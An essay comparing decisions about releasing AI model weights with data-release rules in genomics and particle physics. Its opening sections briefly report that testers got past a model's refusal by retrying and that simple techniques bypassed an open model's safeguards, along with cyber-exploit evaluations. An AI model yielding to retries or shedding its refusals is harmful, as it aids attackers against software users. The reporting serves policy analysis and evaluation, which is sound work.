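# What Large Scientific Collaborations Teach About Releasing AI Model Weights

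## Model weights, scientific data and the reasons for holding them back

Model weights are the numbers a trained AI model uses to compute its output. A language model is a fairly short program that uses billions of them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the program's output is good, and the developer then saves them to files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, so the developer must decide whether to share them with nobody outside the company, a few approved partners, or everyone. Large scientific collaborations have faced similar decisions about their data since the 1990s and have left a long record of what happened.

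### What a holder of weights can do

Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the model takes 11 or 12 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $300,000 at early-2025 prices, or eight chips for a compressed version. The paper distinguishes release from access, since a free download is of little use to someone who cannot run the model. But users don't have to buy the chips. They can rent them or pay a hosting firm, and some small models run on a personal computer.

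Someone past that barrier can run the model privately, without the developer receiving any record of it. They can copy the model, share it and remove its safeguards. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples they choose, perhaps to improve its Swahili or its knowledge of tax law.

Filters, abuse monitoring and user bans depend on the developer's own computers, so they don't apply to someone running a private copy of a model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of the weights themselves. But people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal just by trying again a few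 times. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the description of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The distinction matters less for safety, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

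Publishing weights is also irreversible. A company that hosts a model can update its filters, cut off a customer or shut the model down, but it can do none of this to copies that other people hold. It can publish a repaired version, but the repair reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own leading models, so the point does not come only from competitors of open-weight developers.

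### What scientific collaborations release

A scientific consortium is a collaboration of many institutions that produces a shared resource under common rules. ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, maps the working parts of the human genome. MalariaGEN studies the genetics of malaria with research groups in developing countries. The collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, record the particles produced when protons collide, and those that run gravitational-wave detectors record tiny distortions of space. Such groups may release DNA sequences, tables linking genetic variants to disease, detector recordings, or catalogues of events with the software needed to read them.

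Model weights and scientific data are both digital files that cannot be recalled once someone has downloaded a copy, so irreversibility alone does not set weights apart. Weights differ because their holder can use the model to perform tasks on request, including tasks the holder could not do alone, whereas getting anything out of particle collision records takes training and time.

### Credit, privacy and danger

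Three quite different worries lead people to restrict access.

The most ordinary reason for holding data back is credit. Scientists may spend years producing data, and their careers depend on the papers that come out of it. If they release it as soon as it is finished, a rival with more analysts may publish first. Jorge Contreras, a legal scholar who has studied the data rules of genomics, thinks immediate release would be best if only science mattered, but he points out that it leaves the producers no chance to publish and advance (Washington University in St. Louis, *Science article has implications for all rapidly developing fields*). The worry is greater when the producers are poor. *Ethical Data Release in Genome-Wide Association Studies in Developing Countries* recounts that MalariaGEN's organisers feared richer groups would publish before researchers in developing countries could.

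One reason to withhold data is to protect the privacy of the people it describes. A genome can identify a person, contains information about their relatives, and can't be changed after a leak, so funders and institutions have restricted access to much human genomic data. In *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research*, Pereira, Gibbs and McGuire (2014) object to blanket restrictions. They found that many research participants agree to open sharing when asked, and they favor letting each person choose, with stronger laws against misuse of the data.

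Danger, as a reason for holding something back, means harm to people who have no connection with the project. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, working cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Z.ai also restricted its own model, GLM-5.3, at first. In August only chosen security partners could use it, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-September Z.ai had made the weights public.

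In physics, the main reasons for withholding data are credit and a related fear that outsiders will misread complicated data. Particle collision data raise no privacy concerns and help no one build a weapon. In human genomics, privacy matters most wherever data describe individuals, with credit close behind. *Bermuda's Legacy* (Contreras, 2010) names five aims behind the field's data policies, including protecting human subjects and preserving the producers' priority in publishing, but not preventing danger to outsiders. For the most capable AI models, danger is the central argument for withholding weights. Developers also have financial reasons to withhold them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) observes that some open-weight developers have trouble raising capital because they give their main product away. For a company that sells access to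 a closed model, safety and profit are both reasons for the same policy, and an outsider cannot easily tell which of them decided it.

The reason for a restriction matters because the three worries, about credit, privacy and danger, change differently over time. A fixed delay can fully resolve the worry about credit, because the team no longer needs the restriction once it has published. A delay does not resolve the worry about privacy, because a genome is as private in ten years as it is today. A delay reduces danger only if somebody uses the time to repair what an attacker would exploit; otherwise it only postpones the harm.

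Scientific data and model weights also differ in who can consent to their release. A research team can waive its head start, and a participant can agree to publish their own genome even if relatives object, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a cyberattack might hit. Enforcement differs too, because rules about credit bind people who need the good opinion of colleagues, journals and funders, and a criminal with a downloaded model does not need it. This is the main reason to doubt that a courtesy between scientists would restrain the misuse of weights.

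### Knowledge latency and rights latency

*Data Sharing, Latency Variables and Science Commons* (Contreras, 2010) compares release rules using two delays that apply to any shared pool of information. Knowledge latency is the time between producing information and making it available to others. Rights latency is the time between making it available and letting others use it freely. Contreras identifies the groups with a stake in the pool, works out what each wants from the policy, and then adjusts the two delays until the groups can accept the result. This method is useful because people who disagree on principle can often agree on a number of months.

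MalariaGEN and ENCODE both allowed delays of up to nine months so that data producers would get credit, but they delayed different things. MalariaGEN delayed access, allowing up to nine months between the day the local investigators got their data and the data's release. This kind of delay is called knowledge latency, and a period in which only the producers hold the data is an embargo. ENCODE released its data as soon as the team had verified them, and anyone could analyse them at once. However, *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)* explains that the producers asked others to hold back genome-wide publications for up to nine months, while leaving them free to publish on one or a few genes. This publication moratorium is a form of rights latency. Either kind of delay can go close to zero. The Bermuda rule of 1996, for example, gave genome researchers 24 hours to release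 new data.

A delay on use after release is harder to enforce for model weights than for genomic data. A publication moratorium works, when it works, because everyone can see who published early, but outsiders can't see someone running a model in private. A developer can publish weights and forbid certain uses for a year, and honest companies will probably comply, but anyone who holds the weights has the full capability from the first day. If the worry is danger, nearly all the protection has to come from knowledge latency, the time before the weights are released.

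### Open-weight models in late 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM series, Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many models, were Chinese open-weight models in August 2026. American companies also publish weights. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks as the strongest American open-weight model.

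How far open models trail closed ones depends on what is measured and the day one counts from. Raschka counts from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of capability. By this measure, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the other 29 days are the time since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its own general index for the first part of 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025.

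The lag seems somewhat longer for cyberattack skills, where the danger argument is strongest. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with closed models and found a lag of four months on 70 short hacking tasks and seven months on simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of a closed model from February.

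Epoch AI's latest estimate, from October, puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scores 165 and the best closed models 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch measures the lag back from October, whereas AISI compared release dates, so the two estimates are closer than they look. All these figures cover only announced models, and private ones may be further ahead.

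There is only one Large Hadron Collider, so if its collaborations keep their data to themselves, nobody else has them. An AI developer that keeps its weights private protects the world only from those weights, and a competitor may publish a model of similar ability within months. The delay works like an embargo whose length nobody chose, and AISI calls it preparation time for defenders.

The case for open weights begins with the control they give users. AISI says users can host a model privately, adapt it to special tasks, and keep a version that no provider can alter or discontinue. It also says some of its own safety research needs the weights. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outsiders scrutinize developers' claims, make research cheaper, and spread power over the technology more widely. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves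 with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Hedlin accepts that open models carry special risks but argues that an American ban would leave the field to China and make those risks worse.

The main worry about releasing model weights is misuse that nobody can monitor or stop. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They sell the closed alternative, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 also helps defenders. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI researchers then used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 for each of six releases.

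People still dispute whether such results add up to disaster. Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He revisited that claim in Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a burst of critical software flaws came to light in October. He largely stands by it, though nervously, and concedes that "fine" understates the turbulence for anyone who expected none. He also notes that a working exploit is only one step in a real attack. The many disclosures don't clearly support either side, since a successful defence also involves finding and reporting flaws.

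### Four tests for a release rule

Release rules tend to look sensible on paper, so what counts is how they fared. Four tests help.

One question about a release rule is whether people obeyed it. ENCODE's moratorium was a request, which may work in a small field where everyone knows everyone but fail in a large one. Another question is whether the rule lasted. US agencies rewrote their timing rules for genome data three times between 1992 and 2007, sometimes because the science had changed and sometimes because they judged the old delay too long. A rule that needs replacing every five years may still be a good one, but a developer who copies it should expect to replace it about as often.

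Restrictions also burden users with months of waiting and paperwork, and they prevent some studies from ever starting. Those studies are easy to overlook because nobody keeps a list of them. Pereira and colleagues are in effect weighing these harms when they complain that blanket limits waste useful data.

The remaining test is whether anyone noticed a breach, whether anyone was punished for it, and whether the damage could be repaired. When someone breaches the terms by publishing early, another team loses priority, but a journal or funder can at least punish the offender. Punishing someone for leaking model weights, however severely, does not stop the people who have the weights from using them.

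## Immediate release by rule in genomics

In February 1996, about fifty scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. Most worked on the Human Genome Project, an international effort that ran from 1990 to 2003 with money from governments and charities. The group agreed that laboratories should put new human DNA sequence online about as fast as they could produce it, long before anyone had written a paper about it. The agreement became known as the Bermuda Principles.

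### What laboratories had to release

Sequencing machines of the 1990s read DNA in short pieces. Software joined overlapping pieces into longer stretches, called assemblies, which still contained gaps and mistakes. People then closed the gaps and corrected the mistakes, a step called finishing, which was the slowest part of the work.

The delegates set a rule for each stage. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces these rules to a whiteboard draft in the handwriting of the British biologist John Sulston. A large sequencing centre was to release every assembly longer than 1 kilobase (1,000 DNA letters) automatically, "preferably daily", on its own website. The delegates doubted that anything shorter would be accurate. Once staff had finished a stretch and marked the known genes in it, the centre was to send it immediately to the three linked public databases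 in the United States, Europe and Japan. Anyone could then use the data, for research or for developing products, without paying or waiting.

The 24-hour deadline came slightly after the meeting. Mark Guyer, a US official who attended, reported afterwards that weekly release might be enough. In April 1997, the US National Human Genome Research Institute gave its own grantees a firm 24-hour deadline and raised the release threshold to 2 kilobases (NHGRI, 2003). The 1997 Bermuda meeting also defined "finished" sequence as having no more than one error in 10,000 letters.

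### From worm laboratories to grant conditions

Sulston proposed the rule with Robert Waterston, an American colleague, and both had brought it from their research on a nematode worm, *C. elegans*. Worm biologists had long shared unpublished results through workshops and a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, partly so that two laboratories would not spend years on the same job. When Sulston began mapping the worm's genome in the 1980s, he mailed copies of the map to colleagues on magnetic tape.

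Until 1993, Sulston and Waterston held back unfinished sequence because they did not want colleagues to build on errors. They changed their minds when assembly software improved, and in late 1994 they began posting unfinished sequence on their laboratories' websites. Maxson Jones and colleagues found notes from January 1996, a month before the Bermuda meeting, showing that Waterston's centre in St. Louis was updating its data nightly. Sulston's Sanger Centre in England, the largest sequencing centre in the world, was updating only weekly, although Sulston was about to propose daily release for everyone.

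The other delegates knew slower systems that worked well enough. US funders already had a six-month rule. The groups mapping the mouse and human genomes had just cut their release time from 90 days to 30, and a plant genome project allowed three months. Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist, boycotted the meeting. He thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was running properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who worked at a non-profit sequencing institute, objected in *Science* to imposing nightly release on every laboratory, because nobody would have reviewed the data. Sulston replied that the nightly data were a pre-release, which people could use or ignore.

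The delegates voted by a show of hands, and according to the official accounts the vote was unanimous. Francis Collins, who ran the genome centre at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one part of his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Olson doubts there was even a majority. The count may not matter much, since most of the people in the room had no authority to commit their governments.

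Funders had more power because they could attach conditions to grants. The Wellcome Trust, the British charity that sponsored the meeting, made the principles a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. That April, Collins's centre attached a looser version to its pilot grants, asking for release "as rapidly as possible". It adopted the 24-hour policy a year later.

### Patents and the race with Celera

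Unlike worm genes, human genes offered a prospect of large profits. In 1991 NIH itself applied for patents on fragments of genes active in the human brain, although nobody yet knew what most of those genes did. The US patent office rejected the first applications and NIH gave up on them in 1994, but by then several companies were filing their own.

A patent requires something new, and a sequence already in a public database is not new, so nightly release left almost no time to patent raw sequence. Researchers could still work out later what a gene does and patent a test or a drug, and Maxson Jones and colleagues stress that many delegates hoped they would. American inventors could also file for up to a year after publication. Many other countries allowed no such period, so there the rule threatened patents on real discoveries as well. This caused much of the trouble with Germany, Japan and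 France.

NIH could not forbid patents, because a 1980 law, the Bayh-Dole Act, gives grantees the first right to patent what they invent with public money. Instead, NIH told grantees that raw sequence was "inappropriate material for patent filing" and promised to monitor what they did. Grantees seem to have complied.

In May 1998, Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome sooner and for far less money than the public project. Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database, patent selected genes and release data every three months. A US congressional committee held a hearing on whether the public project was still worth paying for. Collins argued there that quarterly release was weaker than the project's 24-hour standard, and that a change of managers or shareholders could end it at any time. The public project survived, and Celera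 never made its quarterly releases. The two sides declared a negotiated tie in 2000.

Maxson Jones and colleagues think this fight gave daily release an undeserved reputation. By releasing data monthly, the public project could still have beaten a quarterly schedule. Daily release had started as a way to coordinate work and catch errors, but its supporters turned it into a symbol of public science when they came under attack.

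The best evidence that open release was beneficial comes from a 2013 study by the economist Heidi Williams. She compared genes first sequenced under the Bermuda rule with genes whose use Celera had restricted through its database terms. The open genes had 20 to 30 per cent more scientific citations, with a similar gain in diagnostic tests. The study is good evidence for free use over restricted use, but it provides little evidence about the speed of release, because it included no genes that were released freely but a few months late.

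### Why laboratories complied, and where they did not

Compliance was easier to get than it would be today because so few people were involved. Cook-Deegan and McGuire (2017) point out in *Moving beyond Bermuda* that representatives of everyone who would contribute data could meet in one room. NIH, the US Department of Energy and the Wellcome Trust backed the rule and were paying for over 90 per cent of the initial sequencing, so a laboratory that refused risked losing its grant and its place in one of the most exciting projects in biology.

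Centres that fell behind were also easy to spot, because each announced in advance which regions it would sequence, and these promises were checked at yearly meetings against what had appeared online. From 1997 a centre could claim only about three times as much as it had released the year before. Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation".

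Germany's research ministry strained the system by promising eight drug and chemical companies an early look at the country's genome data. A laboratory could keep new data confidential for up to six months, and the companies then got three months of privileged access before the data became public. In March 1997 Collins and a colleague at the Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that a programme with such restrictions was not really taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to refuse a grant of about $12 million unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted the sequencing laboratories, though it kept the old rule for other genome research until 2004. It later told Maxson Jones and colleagues that it could not trace any patent to the companies' early access.

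Japan got a similar letter in 1998, complaining that only one of its four centres was releasing unfinished sequence on time. Japanese officials never adopted the rule in writing. Yoshiyuki Sakaki, who led the sequencing there, recalls an unwritten agreement that let him release his data. France's national centre followed the rule for its own projects but could not promise to do so in work with outside partners. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accepted daily release.

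Many laboratories still missed the daily deadline. In 1997 some centres were releasing data only once a quarter, for technical reasons, and some directors never tried to release it daily. Cook-Deegan and McGuire say that the project could not monitor compliance closely and never fully enforced the rule. But laboratories did release data before publication, which was what mattered for coordinating the work.

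### Fort Lauderdale and Toronto

Within a few years, the original rule no longer suited the way laboratories sequenced genomes. They had begun to use whole-genome shotgun sequencing, Celera's method, in which they break up an entire genome, read the pieces and assemble them only near the end. If they had been required to release only assemblies, they would have released nothing for most of such a project. In December 2000 NHGRI therefore told its grantees to release the raw machine readings every week.

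That exposed the producers to competitors earlier than ever, so NHGRI let others use the readings for any purpose except publishing a complete genome assembly or another large-scale analysis before the producers did. This publication moratorium had no end date. Hardly anyone minded until early 2002, when scientists began to argue over whether public databases should have such limits. The Wellcome Trust called a meeting about it in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003.

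Participants at the Fort Lauderdale meeting reaffirmed the Bermuda rule for all kinds of sequence data. They also extended rapid release to "community resource projects", which are set up specifically to make data or materials for other scientists to use. An ordinary laboratory testing its own hypothesis did not count as one. The participants divided responsibility for the system among three groups. Funders were to support rapid release and pay for the databases, producers were to release early and without restrictions, and users were to cite the source and respect the producers' interest in publishing a first analysis of their own data.

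In the policy it wrote afterwards, NHGRI kept the 24-hour deadline for assemblies and gave laboratories one week for raw readings. It encouraged producers to publish a description of each project at the start, so that users could cite it. It acknowledged that some users would behave badly, and called this a "necessary risk" of immediate release. It placed no binding restrictions on users, and relied on journals and grant reviewers to hold them to good conduct.

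A meeting in Toronto in May 2009 extended the approach beyond genomics. NHGRI's *Prepublication Data Sharing* (2009) lists the additions, which include chemical structures, data on the body's small molecules and annotated clinical collections such as tissue banks. The participants also suggested good practice for funders, journal editors and scientists. Users could analyse unpublished data freely but should let the data's producers publish the first analysis of the whole data set.

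### How long the moratoria lasted

Consortia turned this etiquette into written terms of very different lengths. The best survey is *Open science and community norms*, in which Joly, Dove and colleagues (2012) looked for the policies of 77 genomics projects and kept the 53 projects that met their criteria. Three quarters of the 53 had some kind of data release policy, and a quarter, mostly large international projects, had a publication moratorium. The survey covers only written policies available in English, and what users did may have differed from those policies.

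Several of the moratoria protected genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people to find variants linked to a disease. The Genetic Association Information Network (GAIN), a US project of this kind, was the first to put a time limit on its moratorium.

| Policy | What users had to hold back | When the moratorium ended |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, 2005 | Analyses of the consortium's data | After the consortium's first papers, with no fixed date |
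| GAIN, 2006 | Publications and presentations | After 9 months |
| NIH policy on genome-wide association studies, 2007 | Submitting papers and presenting results | Up to 12 months after the data set became available |
| International Cancer Genome Consortium, 2010 | Global analyses only | When a member project published, or 12 months after a set amount of data was out; in any case 2 years after first release |

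The cancer consortium's two-year moratorium was the longest, but it covered less than GAIN's. Someone studying a single gene could publish straight away, while a GAIN user had to wait nine months to publish any result. It was also much harder to work out when the cancer consortium's moratorium ended. The consortium released data continuously, so a user had to know when the set amount had come out and whether any member had published yet. Joly and colleagues ask whether a new batch of data should restart the moratorium, and say more evidence is needed on how well time-limited moratoria work.

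Some consortia restricted the use of their data without setting an end date. The 1000 Genomes Project, which catalogued human genetic variation, reserved the first global analysis for itself. *The international Genome sample resource (IGSR)* explains that this restriction has since lapsed because the project has published all its data.

Producers often found the periods too short. In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a survey of 175 genetic epidemiologists, 56 per cent disagreed that the moratorium in NIH's database was long enough. Only 24 per cent had ever put data into it, so the complaint was not limited to people who had deposited data. The response rate was 27 per cent, and people who were unhappy with the policy may have been more likely to answer. *Is the NIH policy for sharing GWAS data running the risk of being counterproductive?* gives the producers'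 reasoning. Finding volunteers and recording their health takes far longer than reading their DNA. A team may have worked for years before the 12 months begin, and then has to race better-equipped American groups.

Guyer (2012), the official who had reported on the first Bermuda meeting, still listed rapid sharing as a basic good in *Lessons from Other Genomics Projects*, a talk to a new African genomics consortium. But he called release policies "situational", because they depend on the type of data and have to accommodate research participants and the needs of investigators.

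### Why NIH dropped its moratorium

In 2014 NIH replaced its 12-month moratorium with a shorter embargo. Under the new Genomic Data Sharing Policy, NIH holds human genomic data for up to six months after a laboratory starts submitting them or until a journal accepts the first paper, whichever comes first. After that, approved users can publish freely. The six months begin after the laboratory has cleaned the data, which typically takes about three months, so the full wait is closer to nine months.

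NIH (2014) explained that users had trouble keeping track of the dates. One data set could have several moratoria for different types of data, so even a careful researcher could break a rule by accident. The problem must have been worse for anyone combining data sets, which is a main reason for sharing them. Users do not have to track dates under an embargo, because they cannot publish on data they have not yet received.

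NIH knew the change would delay outsiders, who could start work on the first day under the moratorium. Some people who commented on the draft warned that rapid release would suffer, while others wanted the embargo stretched to 12 or 18 months. Joly and colleagues describe an earlier draft with the same six-month period, which NIH shelved in 2011 when budget cuts threatened the archive that would have held the data. That draft exempted community resource projects, whose data were to stay immediately available.

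Joly and colleagues thought a publicly funded project could rarely justify an embargo, though they made an exception for consortia like MalariaGEN. But embargoes have lasted, and *The European Reference Genome Atlas*, an account of a project to sequence Europe's plants and animals, describes a pilot in which members shared data with one another immediately, while each team could keep its data out of public archives for up to two years.

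NIH's 2014 policy was also stricter than the Fort Lauderdale etiquette because it made compliance a term of every award it covered, and NIH could withhold money from grantees who did not comply. The policy was still in force more than a decade later, and NIH issued new security standards for its controlled-access databases in September 2025.

### Who could require the release of model weights

A funder could copy this method for AI by paying for a model on condition that the developer publishes the weights. Some existing models would meet that condition. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has published the OLMo series of models since February 2024. Both teams also released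 their training code, the training data or the means to rebuild it, and copies of the weights saved partway through training, which is much more than most open-weight developers publish. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute to build open models for science, a little under half of it public money.

Both teams released their models willingly, since openness was the purpose of their projects. The projects are good evidence that public and charitable money can produce open models. They don't show that a funder could force a reluctant developer to release one, in the way that the German laboratories' ministry was forced in 1997.

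Enforcing such a rule would be much harder with frontier models. The Human Genome Project's planners expected to spend about $200 million a year, and most of the world's human sequencing depended on a few funders who agreed with each other. The leading AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so they can turn down a grant whose conditions they dislike. Germany gave way mainly because its scientists wanted to stay in the project, but there is no comparable consortium that OpenAI or Anthropic would mind being excluded from. A government could attach release conditions to time on public supercomputers, but these would mostly bind universities and non-profits, the developers most likely to publish anyway.

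Companies do release weights without any such pressure when it suits their business. The drug company Merck had a similar motive in genomics in 1994. It was worried that other firms' patents on gene fragments would get in the way of its own research, so it paid Waterston's centre to sequence such fragments and put them in a public database within 48 hours. By August 1995 the centre had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck gained by making sure no rival could own the raw material. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a related argument for open weights in July 2024, when he wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

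Commercial release is unreliable because the company can change its mind. A year after that letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open. Z.ai alone decided to restrict GLM-5.3 and then to publish it. Collins had made the same complaint about Celera's promise of quarterly data, and he was right. A grant condition is firmer because the developer accepts it before knowing how valuable the result will be.

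For weights, though, that firmness is also a danger. The Bermuda rule needed no exception for dangerous data, because nobody there had to worry that a stretch of the reference genome could be used as a weapon. Olson's complaint that a day is too short to check the data applies even more to a model, because testing what it can do takes time and released weights can't be recalled. Copies saved partway through training are riskier in one respect, since developers usually add refusal training near the end. These risks have not mattered much for Apertus and OLMo, which were well behind the frontier when they were released. A funder that paid for a more capable model on Bermuda terms would be committing to release it before anyone knew what it could do.

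## Scheduled delay in particle physics and astronomy

Genomics funders wanted new data online within a day, but the physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, chose to wait years. The LHC collides protons, and sometimes lead nuclei, inside four large detectors called ATLAS, CMS, LHCb and ALICE. A separate collaboration built and runs each detector. CMS alone has about 2,300 authors at 246 institutes, according to *Open data from the CMS experiment at the LHC* (McCauley, 2026). In December 2020 all four collaborations endorsed a common data-release policy. CERN (2020), the laboratory that hosts them, announced that research-quality data would start to come out about five years after collection, with the aim of releasing all of each experiment's data by the time it closed.

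### The four data levels

A detector records electrical signals from millions of sensors. Software then works out which particles caused the signals and their energy and direction, a step called reconstruction. CERN's policy (2020) sorts the data into four levels.

| Level | What it contains | What an outsider can do with it | When it comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published results, with the numbers behind them | Test a new theory against a finished measurement | With the paper |
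| 2 | Small, simplified samples | Teach or learn, but not publish research | When each experiment chooses |
| 3 | Reconstructed collisions, with simulations, software and documentation | Carry out a new analysis from start to finish | From about five years after a run of the collider ends |
| 4 | Raw detector signals | Redo the reconstruction | Mostly never, apart from small samples |

The five-year delay applies only to level 3 data. Once these data are released, anyone can use them for any purpose, because the experiments waive their copyright. The experiments ask users to cite the data and to make clear that their papers do not come from the collaboration. Users face no publication moratorium, so the whole delay is knowledge latency.

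Raw data is excluded for practical reasons. The files are enormous and mostly stored on tape, and interpreting them takes huge computing resources and close knowledge of the detector. CERN says that even members of the collaborations have no general access to raw data. A central team reconstructs the data for everyone.

The delay can be much longer than five years, because the five years are counted from the end of a run, a period of several years in which the collider operates at similar energies. Run 2 lasted from 2015 to 2018, so the experiments could keep a collision recorded in 2015 private until the end of 2023 without missing a deadline. Even then, they only aim to begin releasing data, and they may hold back anything their members are still analysing. CMS also limits releases to 20 per cent of the data of a given kind while it still plans to collect more. The CMS collaboration's board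 has to approve every release and can change its date and size (Carrera, 2021, *LHC experiments and their Open Data*).

### Why the physicists wanted a delay

Credit was the main concern, as it often was in genomics. Physicists have a strong claim to it, because they may spend ten or twenty years designing and building a detector before it records anything. Jamie Boyd led the group that wrote the policy. He recalls in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Bellis, Boyd and colleagues, 2026), a status report on the field, that the experimental collaborations worried about losing ownership of their data and about the cost of releasing them.

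Outsiders have accepted this argument too. *Jet Substructure Studies with CMS Open Data* (2017), the first outside analysis of the 2010 CMS data, recommends that collaboration members keep first priority. It also warns against using open data to bypass the strict review that a collaboration gives its own papers.

Calibration also takes time. Sensors drift and age, and physicists have to correct for this before they can rely on the measured energies. Only people who know the hardware can make these corrections properly, and they often reprocess a whole run when they find a better one. If they released the data early, outsiders would be working with numbers that the collaboration was about to replace.

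The remaining worry was that outsiders would misinterpret the data, for example by mistaking a quirk of the detector for a new particle. The policy warns that they will lack the "vast amount of tacit knowledge" inside the collaborations, and makes them responsible for their own claims. But a delay does little to prevent these mistakes, because an outsider who would misread the data in 2020 would probably still misread them in 2025 unless somebody had written better instructions in the meantime.

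A long delay can even make mistakes more likely, because the people who understand the detector retire or move on. BaBar, an American experiment, stopped taking data in 2008. When physicists went back to its data in 2024 to look for a rare decay, they needed colleagues who remembered the oddities of the original software. Files can also become corrupt over time, as DELPHI, an experiment at CERN's previous collider, found when it recently checked its archive. It had lost the original recording of the first pair of W particles seen at a collider of that type, and recovered the event only because another file contained a copy.

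### What came out, and when

CMS began releasing data well before the common policy. In November 2014 it released about 27 terabytes of data from 2010, the first research data from any LHC experiment. Research Information's *CERN makes public first data of LHC experiments* reported that CMS was then committed to releasing data three years after collection, though the 2010 data had taken four. Rao's *CERN CMS releases 300 terabytes of research data from LHC* (2016) describes the April 2016 release of more than 300 terabytes, including half of CMS's 2011 collisions. By 2021 CMS had relaxed its promise to half the data after six years and the rest within ten.

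The other experiments had released little or nothing for research when they endorsed the policy, but by 2021 most had set release dates.

| Experiment | Promise in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CMS | Half of the data after 6 years, all within 10 | Completed its Run 1 proton data on time in December 2022. Released 2016 data in 2024, about two years late. Was still preparing half of the 2017 data in July 2026 |
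| LHCb | Half of a run 5 years after it ends, all after 10 | Completed Run 1 in December 2023, some ten months late. Opened Run 2 in February 2026, about two years late |
| ATLAS | Regular releases in line with the common policy | First research data in July 2024, about seven months after the five-year mark for Run 2 |
| ALICE | Half of Run 1 by 2023, 10 per cent of Run 2 by 2024 | Released only a fraction of its 2010 data from Run 1, and about 5 per cent of Run 2 in October 2025 |

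All four experiments have released research data, and all four have missed release dates, ALICE by the most. *Open Science in ALICE* (Pachmayer and Castillo Castellanos, 2021) gave 2028 as the target for releasing half of the Run 2 data, and the collaboration now expects to get there in 2029. It spent much of the time converting old data to a new format, which shrank one set of lead collisions from about 1,200 terabytes to 52.

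In July 2024, ATLAS released 65 terabytes of data from the proton collisions of 2015 and 2016, about a quarter of its Run 2 data. It has since added lead collisions and about a petabyte of simulated collisions. Marshall (2026), in *ATLAS Open Data (and AI)*, says that the limit on further releases is almost entirely staff effort, and that nobody in the collaboration has yet objected in principle to a well-justified request for more. Marshall works on the open data programme and may be optimistic, but if he is right, the old fear of losing ownership has faded and the main obstacle is now the work of preparing data.

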